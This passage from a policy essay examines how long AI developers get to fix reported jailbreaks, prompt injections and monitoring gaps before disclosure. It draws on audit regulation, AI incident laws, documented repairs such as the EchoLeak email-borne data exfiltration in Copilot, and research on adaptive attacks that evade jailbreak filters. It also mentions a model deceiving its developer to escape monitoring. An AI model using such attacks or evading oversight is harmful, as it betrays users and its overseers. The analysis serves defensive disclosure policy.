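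This window gives an audit firm a year of silence as an incentive to fix a problem such as bad staff training, because the firm can avoid embarrassment permanently by fixing it. A jailbreak is kept quiet for a different reason, which is that attackers could use it. They can't do anything with the news that an audit firm trains its staff badly. The same bargain could be offered to an AI company that skips its promised safety tests.

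The incentive works only if firms dislike publication, and some evidence suggests they have reason to. Nagy (2014) found in *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* that audit firms lost market share after the board published its criticisms of their quality controls. Clients may have concluded that the audits were poor, or just wanted to avoid awkward questions from investors. Either way, the loss of business makes the threat of publication believable. AI customers might react less strongly, since changing auditors is easier than rebuilding a product around a different model.

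Publication can also take longer than 12 months. The board issued its report on its 2007 inspection of Deloitte in May 2008, but published the quality-control criticisms in October 2011, after deciding that the firm hadn't dealt with them adequately. Deloitte's clients waited over three years to read them because the law set a deadline for the firm to fix the problems but none for the board to decide whether it had. Three years would be far too long for an AI model, which its developer may have replaced several times by then.

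Permanent secrecy is harder to defend. If an audit firm repairs its weaknesses in time, its clients never learn which ones existed while it was checking their accounts. Critics object to much the same secrecy about resolved jailbreaks in Anthropic's bounty. When the criticism concerns a company practice, a regulator could instead reward prompt repair by publishing the criticism and the repair together.

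The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, uses a similar arrangement. It usually gives an agency between seven and 30 days to comment on a draft report. Federal law allows more than 30 days only if the agency shows that it needs the time and that the report will probably be more accurate as a result. GAO then publishes the report with the agency's comments, whether or not the agency has fixed anything. It also keeps a public list of its recommendations and marks which ones agencies have carried out.

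An agency that needs two years to replace a computer system still gets only a few weeks to correct errors in GAO's draft report before publication, so the public can watch the repair. In recent years, GAO has counted roughly three-quarters of its recommendations as carried out within four years, which suggests that early publication doesn't stop agencies from making repairs. But agencies have to answer to Congress, and many AI companies wouldn't face comparable pressure.

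For a missing safety test or a poor whistleblowing policy, GAO's method seems better than the audit board's. Neither method would be safe for a working jailbreak without changes. The audit board publishes the details if the firm fails to fix the problem, and publishing a jailbreak would put the public at risk because of the developer's delay. An AI regulator could still decide, as the board does, whether a fix is good enough.

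### What AI laws require

Several AI laws now require developers to report problems to outside authorities by set deadlines. These laws mostly concern incidents, meaning events that have already happened.

| Rules | When the developer must report | Who receives the report | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for an imminent risk, an appropriate authority such as the police | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
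| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Annual reports from that office |
| The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice | Within two to 15 days of a serious incident, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No automatic publication of incident reports |

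None of the three sets a deadline for the developer to fix the problem. In California, a company can comply fully with the reporting rule by reporting on day 15, even if the flaw stays unfixed for a year.

The European code comes closest. A developer that has signed it must send updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The 60-day deadline therefore doesn't limit how long the repair may take. The regular updates make it harder for a company to forget about the incident, and they give officials a record of its reasons for any delay. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also request that a developer take particular measures, and can fine one that doesn't comply. It could in principle attach a date to such a request, but it doesn't have to, nor does it have to tell the public if the developer misses the date.

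Many findings never reach these systems. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes, for instance, deaths and injuries from a loss of control over a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A jailbreak found by a researcher doesn't obviously qualify if nobody has used it to cause harm, so the law gives her no date on which she can expect a repair.

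SB 53 also exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, so journalists can't get them through a records request. The annual summary will combine incidents without identifying the companies. Californians might learn from it that developers reported eleven incidents last year, but not which of them involved the chatbot their hospital uses. These rules protect security details and encourage companies to report frankly, but they do little to help a customer compare two suppliers.

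The same law handles redactions better. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted versions for five years.

The laws also give outside assessors a limited role. SB 53 requires large developers to say how far third parties were involved in assessing a model, but doesn't require an audit. The European code generally calls for independent evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions for models that are similar to ones already judged safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. Most of the results go to the AI Office. The developer publishes a summary only if the public needs one to assess or reduce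 the risk, and may leave out sensitive material.

Governments have therefore given themselves the information they would need to set a repair date, but mostly haven't decided to set one. Whether they should depends partly on how well public bodies have handled findings they already had.

### Findings that stayed in the drawer

Kolt and colleagues say that a government body receiving sensitive safety reports must keep secrets, understand the technology, have the authority to act, and be independent enough to act impartially. Of these, the US record is weakest on independence.

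In October 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, ran a two-day exercise at a security conference in Virginia with Humane Intelligence, the company Chowdhury heads. Around 40 researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama model. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Some systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance on cyberattacks. NIST finished its report but never published it.

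None of the reasons for a remediation window explains this. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the developers could learn about the flaws at once, and NIST could have published the totals without the methods. People familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that the cause was hostility to work on diversity. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult even under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the motive remains uncertain. The report would have been useful to other researchers, who also missed the results of a test of NIST's own guidance, in which participants found some risk categories too vague to use.

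The second case concerns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing unit and part of NIST. In early May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would give CAISI new models to test before release. The announcement disappeared from the department's website within about a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

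A broader restriction came a month later. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* story, reports that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Trump's June order. Testing continued. The story relies on unnamed sources. The White House's reply praised Cairncross but didn't address the halt.

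No written order has come to light. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross on 26 June to ask that CAISI be allowed to publish its research as far as possible. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the Commerce Secretary in August why officials had blocked the reports. Both letters cite press accounts of the restriction, so they show that members of both parties took it seriously but don't independently confirm it.

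The halt also wasn't complete. CAISI (2026) finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 8 July and put the findings on its website. The same month it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which it wrote with the UK AI Security Institute about another Chinese model. According to Khanna, they found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting to develop cyberattacks.

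Both exceptions concern foreign competitors. Two reports are too few to show a policy, and the Trump administration had told CAISI in 2025 to study Chinese models. Still, a government that publishes flaws in its rivals' models but not in its own companies' models would be a poor choice to set a date meant to be the same for everyone. Khanna adds that even the reports on Chinese models had stopped covering propaganda and censorship, which CAISI was supposed to study.

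By November the Trump administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* says it had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent head. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked its staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. The centre still publishes guidance on how to test models, but this doesn't include what its tests found. In late November it asked for comments on the draft announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

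The June order may restrict findings further. It sets up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and Budd writes that it lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Developers can't fix weaknesses they don't know about. The NSA also collects intelligence, so it may sometimes prefer that a flaw in another party's model stay unfixed. There are good reasons to classify a detailed test of a model's ability to attack a power grid, but an agency with mixed motives shouldn't alone decide who is told.

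Outsiders have learned little about how the new system works. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents on the administration's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The British comparison

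The UK AI Security Institute kept publishing throughout. In July 2026 it released results on the cyber abilities of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and said it would test Kimi K3 in the same way once the developer released it for download. The institute also publishes on American models. *Policy Pulse* notes that in its May research, the institute named Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the first model to carry out a simulated intrusion from start to finish on its own.

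The British institute is also much larger than CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that it has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, while AP puts the American budget, $10 million a year, at about an eighth of the British one. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several weaknesses that the British institute found, and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies didn't mention.

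The British institute is more clearly independent when it measures what a model can do than when it reports weaknesses in a model's safeguards. It can download an open model and publish its measurements when it likes. But the weaknesses it found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release appeared in the companies' own documents, which come out at launch, so the developers' launch schedules largely determined when the public heard about them. The institute has no direct regulatory powers and relies on developers for early access.

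Timing can matter even more for an open model than for a hosted one. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 says the model's weights, the files needed to run it, were due for release by 27 July, so the two institutes presumably published before then. A 90-day embargo would only have kept users uninformed while copies of the model spread.

A private clearinghouse would still be exposed to politics. CERT/CC belongs to the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre sponsored by the US Department of Defense, so a determined administration could put pressure on it too. An international body would be harder for one government to silence but slower to reach agreement.

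Limiting what any one body can do in secret may be safer. A clearinghouse could announce in advance how many days a developer normally gets, and post a notice when each window opens, as Project Zero does for software. Outsiders would then notice if a date passed without publication. The clearinghouse could also send reports to governments in more than one country, and let the researcher publish a general account herself if it missed its date. Otherwise, if it could extend an embargo forever, it would have the same power to suppress a finding that the developer used to have.

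## How long AI safety fixes take and who can confirm them

The developer, assessor or clearinghouse that sets the publication date has to estimate how long the repair will take. Switching off a feature may take an afternoon, while retraining a model may take months. There is little public evidence on how long repairs have taken, and even less on whether they worked.

### Five kinds of repair

The simplest fix is to change what a product is allowed to do. For example, the developer of the hospital's email agent can remove its permission to forward mail. Engineers can check this fix like any other code, because without that permission the agent can't forward a file, whatever an attacker writes to it. But hospital staff who used the feature lose it too, and restoring it safely takes more work.

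Microsoft needed a bigger fix for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and other Office programs. An attacker could extract private data from the assistant by emailing its user, who didn't have to click on anything. Aim Security, the start-up that found the flaw, told Microsoft in January 2025. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April, but further security problems emerged in May. Aim waited for a full fix before publishing on 11 June.

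Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side". He said the flaw was so new that it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. The flaw's novelty may explain less of the delay than he suggests, because Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Either way, some of the five months went on involving and briefing teams, which Microsoft could presumably do faster next time.

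A developer can block a jailbreak without fixing the underlying weakness in the model by updating the filter that screens the model's inputs or outputs. Engineers collect examples of the jailbreak, use a language model to write many similar ones, and train the filter to block them while letting ordinary requests through. They then set how suspicious a request must look before the filter blocks it, and count how many harmless requests it now blocks.

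Retraining changes the model itself. Engineers have to prepare new training examples, run the training and check that the model hasn't become worse at other tasks. Every product built on the model may behave a little differently, so agent developers have to test their products again.

To fix a gap in a company's internal monitoring, engineers have to record the actions the monitor missed, change the monitor to recognise them, and make sure somebody responds to the alarm. They can test the fix by staging the misbehaviour and checking whether the alarm goes off.

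Changing a company practice may need little engineering. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that limited its use for developing frontier language models, and users couldn't see them working. On 10 June, the day after the release, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had decided to make them visible and apologised. It takes longer to show that a company keeps to a new practice. If a developer promises to run a safety test before every release, an assessor can't confirm that it does so until the next release.

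### Documented repair times

Few published cases include dates for both the report and the fix. The table lists two that come close, one where the only evidence of a fix came from the company, and one with no known fix.

| Finding | Repair | Developer told | Fixed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Changes to the product | January 2025 | May 2025, after a first attempt in April | Three to five months |
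| Bypass of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards | New filter | Around 12 June 2026 | By 30 June 2026 | About three weeks or less |
| Gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents | Patches to production safeguards | By 11 August 2026 | By 22 October 2026, according to OpenAI | 72 days or less from the end of the test |
| Universal jailbreak reported to xAI | None announced | October 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |

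The date of Microsoft's final patch comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Anthropic hasn't said when it first heard of the Fable 5 bypass, but the model had been out for only three days when the government's order came, so the table can't be off by much. None of these companies has mentioned retraining its main model as part of its fix, so outsiders can only guess how long retraining takes.

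These cases are a selected sample and could make repairs look slower or faster than they usually are. EchoLeak drew attention partly because it was unusual, and unusual flaws probably take longer to repair. Anthropic worked on Fable 5 while a government order kept the product off the market, which would hurry any company. An average of completed repairs also leaves out the worst cases, the findings that developers never repair. Confidentiality agreements hide other cases, and some finders don't publish the dates. For example, Goldman mentions that Aim had also run malicious code on developers' machines through coding agents, but doesn't say how long the fix took.

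Even one well-dated case is useful for testing a deadline. If Aim had given Microsoft 90 days, the deadline would have fallen in April 2025 or on May 1, when Microsoft had at best an incomplete fix. A 14-day extension probably wouldn't have been enough either. But a company that knew it had 90 days might have found the right teams sooner.

### Can developers fix jailbreaks quickly?

Google thinks its reporting system for security bugs is a poor fit for jailbreaks. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a new bounty programme for flaws in Google's AI products. According to SecurityWeek, the programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions that an attacker inserts into the material a model reads) and alignment problems, though Google still encourages people to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google's stated reason is that fixing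 such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines.

In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google had earlier described a plan to pay selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates. A small change of wording can make an old jailbreak look new, so a company may have fewer flaws to repair than it has reports.

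Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Their wording closely matches that of *Rapid Response*, a November 2024 study by Peng, Michael and colleagues. Neither is an independent judge of the study, because Barton-Cooper works at MATS, the research training programme where it began, and staff at Gleave's FAR.AI helped with the computing.

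Peng and colleagues tested six known jailbreaking strategies on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, each with a filter in front of it. They then gave the defence a single successful example of each strategy. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the researchers compared five ways of using these to improve the defence. Retraining the filter on the imitations together with ordinary requests worked best.

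This cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants the filter hadn't seen by a factor of more than 15. Adding all the imitations to the original training examples lowered the average success rate across both kinds of attack from 12% to about 1.3%. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

These results are good evidence that a developer can sometimes block a reported jailbreak without a long research project. But the models are now old, and the researchers chose the unseen variants in advance, whereas a real attacker would probe the updated filter for whatever it still missed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

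They also set out conditions for rapid response to work. The developer has to notice new jailbreaks soon and be organised to update its system fast, and each failure has to do fairly little harm. If one harmful answer could cause serious damage by itself, they think relying only on rapid response may be inadequate. A jailbreak that yields weapons instructions may be such a case, so the research behind the optimistic view is least reassuring about the jailbreaks that most worry Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

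*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, got past published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. The inventors of the JBShield defence had reported that no adapted attack succeeded against it, but *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a new attack designed to evade it.

Rapid response lets defenders update their filters after new attacks appear. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that learned from each new wave of jailbreaks. The filter reached its best performance against some simple kinds of jailbreak after two updates, while more complex kinds needed more. A newer attack provides weaker supporting evidence. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), Anthropic's preliminary analysis found that training filters on examples of that attack "may improve" their detection of unseen examples.

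Google and its critics are partly talking about different tasks. Making a model that nobody can jailbreak would take a long time, and Anthropic considers it probably impossible. Blocking one reported jailbreak and close variants of it is a much smaller task, and Anthropic did something similar for Fable 5 in about three weeks. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic now proposes to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed their severity. A remediation window only has to be long enough for the smaller task, since the longer one can continue after publication.

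A quick repair still depends on the right engineers getting the examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools inside Google's products. One was a thumbs-down button, which produced no acknowledgement and let them complain about an answer but not explain a method. Another was a legal complaint form, and Google says submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. If a company receives reports this way, a repair that needs a week of engineering could take months.

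### What counts as fixed?

A filter may block the exact prompt in the report but let through a reworded one. It may also make an attack less likely to work without stopping it. An assessor who tries the original prompt once and gets a refusal will miss both problems.

A fix can also block too much. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 sometimes stops harmless coding requests, in which case the user is notified and an older model, Opus 4.8, handles the request. Anthropic had already set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin" against letting harmful ones through. A filter that blocked every chemistry question would do very well on a test of chemical-weapons jailbreaks, so a fair retest has to include harmless questions.

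A jailbreak can also fail every trial after a repair by chance. Suppose it worked in 20 of 100 trials before the repair and in 0 of 100 afterwards. The repair clearly helped, but the jailbreak may still work occasionally. If its true success rate were 3%, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. That is just under the conventional 5% cutoff for ruling a value out, so the 95% upper bound on the remaining success rate is about 3%.

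When a test produces no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about three divided by the number of trials. About 300 trials without a success bring the bound down to 1%, and about 3,000 bring it down to 0.1%.

Such small rates matter because attackers can try again. If a jailbreak works 3% of the time, someone who tries it 50 times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. At 1%, the chance is still about 39%. The harm also depends on what the attacker gets. Anthropic says Fable 5 may give information that isn't detailed enough to help a cyberattacker in the few cases its new filter doesn't block. A retest should therefore grade the answers that get through as well as count them.

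The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what attackers will do. Repeating one prompt a hundred times measures only how often that prompt works. A slightly different version might still work one time in five, and repeating the original more times would not reveal it.

### What a convincing retest needs

The assessor should first repeat the original test unchanged, so that only the repair is different. She should then try variants the developer hasn't seen, since its engineers may have trained the filter on every example in her report. She should run enough trials to support whatever the developer wants to claim. "We found no successes in 300 attempts" is more useful than "the issue is resolved".

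She also needs to test the version people use. A developer might show her a repaired copy on an internal server while customers still have the old one, or change the public model again a week later.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should publish results from before and after they add safeguards, covering both a version of the model that refuses nothing and the protected version that the public uses. The paper is about safeguards in general, not repairs to a reported flaw.

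Testing a model only with its safeguards in place can make it look safer than it is. Attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks, so the harmful help testers get from the model is only a lower bound on what an attacker could get. Testing the model without safeguards shows what an attacker could gain if every safeguard failed, but not how likely that is.

Whether a model is safe to release depends on both its abilities and how reliably it refuses harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues think a model that has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them may be safe to offer through the company's own servers, but not as a download, because users could remove the safeguards. A model without dangerous abilities may be safe to release today even if it refuses unreliably, though its developer should improve the safeguards before building a more capable one. If a model has dangerous abilities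 and complies with harmful requests, the developer needs stronger safeguards before deploying it in any form.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) illustrates this with four models that are now old. Two of them, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, had similar chemistry knowledge, both scoring 70 to 75% on a set of questions. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests that the researchers based on those questions, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. The researchers had no access to models without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough not to trigger them. Most outside assessors would also lack that access.

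For a repaired flaw, the same reasoning suggests publishing the success rate before the fix, the rate after it, and whether the model behind the safeguard can still give the dangerous answer. The earlier rate shows whether the test could detect the flaw. Zero successes in 100 trials is much stronger evidence of a fix if there used to be 20 than if there used to be one. If the model can still give the answer, the next jailbreak that gets past the safeguard will bring the danger back. None of this reveals how the original jailbreak worked.

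The AI Assurance Lab at UMass Chan Medical School, which assesses AI systems that people use to learn medicine, has rules for retesting. The school's *Reports, Remediation, and Reassessment* separates factual review, remediation and reassessment into three steps. An applicant may fix the problems the lab identified and ask for more testing. The lab then decides whether a limited retest is enough or the system needs a new full assessment, and it confirms the scope, schedule and fee in writing before the work starts.

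The lab's findings apply only to the version and configuration it tested. A new model, a material change to the system's instructions or a change to its safety controls may call for reassessment. Almost any fix for an AI safety flaw would involve one of these changes, so the fixed product is partly untested. Not every filter update necessarily needs a full assessment, but the assessor is better placed to decide than the developer, which would save time and money by choosing a smaller test.

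The assessor must also be free to say that the repair failed. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the update and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Bowen and colleagues would want this kind of outside test of both versions, but Anthropic's announcement gives no figures from CAISI. CAISI also reportedly stopped issuing its own publications that month, so the public might not have heard if it had found a serious flaw in the new filter.

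Other arrangements can also leave the public without independent confirmation that a fix works. METR and Redwood Research hadn't verified OpenAI's patches to its monitoring when they published their summary. If a researcher in Anthropic's biological bounty discovers that an old jailbreak works again, they need the company's consent to say so, because the agreement covers even resolved jailbreaks.

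The remediation window also has to include time for a retest. If a developer with 30 days delivers its new filter on day 29, the assessor has one day to run several hundred trials and think of new variants of the jailbreak. The two sides could agree at the start that the repair is due on day 23, which leaves a week for testing. If the jailbreak still works in five of 100 trials, the assessor can announce on day 30 that the first repair was incomplete and keep the method private while the developer tries again.

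## Whether a delay reduces harm

A remediation window protects people only if early publication would hurt them more than silence does, so repair time alone doesn't determine how long an assessor should stay silent. Which is more harmful depends on how many attackers already know about the flaw, how many more would learn of it from the publication, and whether a deadline would make the developer work faster. Researchers have measured all three for software flaws, mostly before anyone used language models to find bugs. Comparable measurements for AI flaws are hard to find.

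### An illustrative model

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. F is the number of days the developer takes to fix the flaw, and T is the number of days until the assessor publishes, both counted from the private report. The flaw does *a* units of harm per day while it is open and private, *b* units per day while it is open and public, and none once the developer has fixed it. The expected harm is

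*a* × (the smaller of F and T) + *b* × (any days by which F exceeds T).

Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 5, so that publication makes an open flaw five times as harmful.

| What happens | Calculation | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| The fix takes 60 days regardless, and the assessor publishes on day 30 | 30 × 1 + 30 × 5 | 180 |
| The fix takes 60 days, and the assessor waits for it | 60 × 1 | 60 |
| A 30-day deadline brings the fix forward to day 35 | 30 × 1 + 5 × 5 | 55 |
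| There is no deadline, and the fix slips to day 200 | 200 × 1 | 200 |

If the developer needs 60 days to fix the problem regardless of what the assessor does, publishing on day 30 triples the harm. If the deadline leads the developer to finish by day 35, the harm is slightly lower than when the assessor waits for a developer who works promptly, and far lower than when the assessor waits for one who lets the work slip.

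If a developer would have finished a fix on day 60 without a deadline, a 30-day deadline reduces harm only if the fix arrives before day 36. If the developer would have taken 200 days, the fix only has to arrive before day 64. The case for a deadline therefore depends heavily on how long developers take without one, and we can't determine that from the few documented repair times.

Whether a delay reduces harm also depends on what the assessor publishes. Announcing that a jailbreak exists, without the method, might raise the daily harm only from 1 to 1.2. In that case, a 30-day deadline reduces total harm if it brings a 60-day repair forward to day 54.

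For some findings *b* is lower than *a*, because publication helps users more than attackers. In the case of the hospital whose email agent can be tricked into forwarding private files, *b* might be 0.5 if a public warning leads most hospitals to switch off forwarding. Total harm over a 60-day repair would then be 30 with immediate publication and 60 with a delay, even if publication doesn't make the developer work any faster.

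Real harm varies over time. It may jump in the week after publication and then fall as people protect themselves, or rise slowly before publication as more attackers find the flaw. With ordinary software, it also continues after the fix is released, until users install it. For a jailbreak that yields weapons instructions, both *a* and *b* stand for a small chance of something terrible, so any number would be a guess.

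In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, the economists Arora, Telang and Xu model a public body that sets the protected period and a vendor that decides when to release its patch. The vendor typically patches later than would be best for society, presumably because its customers bear much of the harm. In the model, the public body does best by shortening the period so that the vendor patches sooner.

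### Does publicity speed up repairs?

The best-known evidence on F comes from two of the same economists. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a site that listed software flaws, to study when vendors released patches. They estimated that disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones.

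Suppose that, in the model, an open flaw has the same small chance of being fixed every day. If publication multiplies that chance by 2.5, the expected remaining wait falls to two-fifths of its former length. Publishing then reduces total harm as long as *b* is less than 2.5 times *a*. If *b* is five times *a*, publishing still increases total harm. But this calculation leaves out the repairs that developers rush through before the deadline to avoid publicity, and prompting those repairs is the main reason for having a deadline.

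Raw comparisons of patch times can mislead. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, used data from Arora and colleagues' study to plot how long publicly and privately disclosed flaws from 2001 to 2003 went without a patch. It presented the result as a challenge to the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. One possible explanation is that finders report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors would fix those first anyway. A statistical model can adjust for severity, but only to the extent that the data records it.

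By July 2025, Project Zero had published only about 3% of its bugs without a patch, which is consistent with the idea that deadlines work. But there was no comparison group, and many of the vendors were large companies that might have fixed most of the bugs within 90 days anyway.

None of this evidence shows how AI developers respond. Publicity is more likely to help when the delay comes from inattention, as it may have at xAI, than when the developer has to retrain a model.

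### Attacks before and after publication

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, measured something close to the difference between *a* and *b*. They worked at Symantec, an antivirus company that had data from 11 million computers. Starting with flaws that were already public, they identified the malicious files that exploited them, then searched older download records for the same files. If a file appeared in the records before its flaw was disclosed, someone had already been exploiting that flaw.

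"Before We Knew It", a study of attacks from 2008 to 2011, identified 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure. For 11 of them, nobody had previously reported such attacks. The attacks before disclosure lasted 312 days on average and up to 30 months. Most hit only a few computers, which suggests that the attackers were choosing their targets. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between two and 100,000.

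This is a weaker argument for silence than it first appears. Nearly all of that range is above the 2.5 that would justify publication in the calculation above, but a count of attacks is a poor measure of harm. A few careful intrusions into government offices can do more damage than thousands of clumsy attempts on home computers. After disclosure, antivirus companies could also write signatures to catch the attacks, so a larger share presumably failed.

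The sample is also unusual because it contains only flaws that attackers were already using. If nobody else knows about a flaw, *a* is zero and publication creates all the danger. The victims of the 18 flaws in the study had gone an average of ten months without a warning. *Policy Pulse* reports a more recent example, a flaw in Cisco's networking software that attackers exploited for about two months in 2026 before its disclosure.

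The results are also hard to apply to AI because many of the later attacks probably hit computers whose owners hadn't installed an available patch. Bilge and Dumitras describe a race between attackers and patching that can go on for years. When a developer repairs a hosted chatbot, that race largely ends the same day. But copying a published jailbreak takes no programming, so misuse could rise more steeply before the repair. Developers could count attempts to use a jailbreak before and after it became public, since they hold the logs.

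### How often two people find the same flaw

An embargo is most useful if nobody else is likely to find the flaw while it lasts. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how likely others are to find the same software flaw, and got quite different results. Both are relevant to whether governments should keep flaws secret for spying, which depends partly on whether an adversary will find the same ones.

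Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and these exploits used "zero-days", flaws with no public fix. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted less than 18 months.

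In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied bug reports for the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it before the patch came out. Of more than 2,600 flaws, mostly of high or critical severity, 12.7% were rediscovered.

For a remediation window, the share found again within about three months matters most.

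| Sample | Found again within about 90 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's exploits | Less than 1% | 5.7% |
| Chrome | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| Android | 20.2% | 21.9% |

Suppose an assessor keeps 100 flaws private for 90 days. In that time, somebody else would find at most one of them at RAND's rate, but 20 at the Android rate, most of them in the first month.

Herr and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in the questions asked and the data used. RAND asked how often flaws in a private collection became public. The collection came from people who built exploits for operational use, and Ablon and Bogart thought it fairly representative of what a sophisticated government might hold. Threatpost adds that such people use varied tools and look for different flaws than public bug hunters do. The people reporting Chrome bugs were often searching the same code, sometimes with the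 same automated tools, so it isn't surprising that they found the same flaws more often. One of the finders could even be Google's own testing system.

Both samples are also imperfect. RAND had accurate dates for only 127 of its 207 exploits, and according to The Intercept (2017), the company that supplied them withheld recent ones. Herr and colleagues could count a second discovery only if someone reported it before the patch, so fast patches make duplicates look rarer than they are. OpenSSL had two recorded duplicates among 57 flaws. Its records list only one group as finding Heartbleed, a flaw that had gone unnoticed for years, though press reports show that two groups found it within days of each other. Herr and colleagues also counted some duplicates that weren't real. They lowered their first estimates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points, partly because Google's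 system had automatically generated many of Chrome's apparent duplicates.

Neither study measures how often a criminal or a hostile government finds the flaw and keeps it secret, which is what an assessor most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about RAND's figure, and it also applies to the estimate by Herr and colleagues. A second bug hunter who also reports the flaw privately does no harm. The rate for attackers could be higher or lower than either estimate.

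These figures are at least nine years old, and AI has probably made them too low. Anthropic and Project Zero both shortened their deadlines partly for this reason, and according to Help Net Security, Anthropic now sees more rediscovery as models improve. Neither published explanation includes a rate, so we don't know how large the change is.

Repairs may not have sped up as much as discovery. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues in a paper summarised by *Policy Pulse* that organisations still take about as long to patch vulnerabilities as they used to, while AI has made finding them faster by orders of magnitude. In the model, faster discovery raises *a* towards *b*. If *a* were 4 instead of 1, publishing on day 30 of a 60-day repair would result in a total harm of 270, against 240 for waiting. Early publication would then add an eighth to the harm instead of tripling it,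 and finishing the repair six days sooner would offset that increase.

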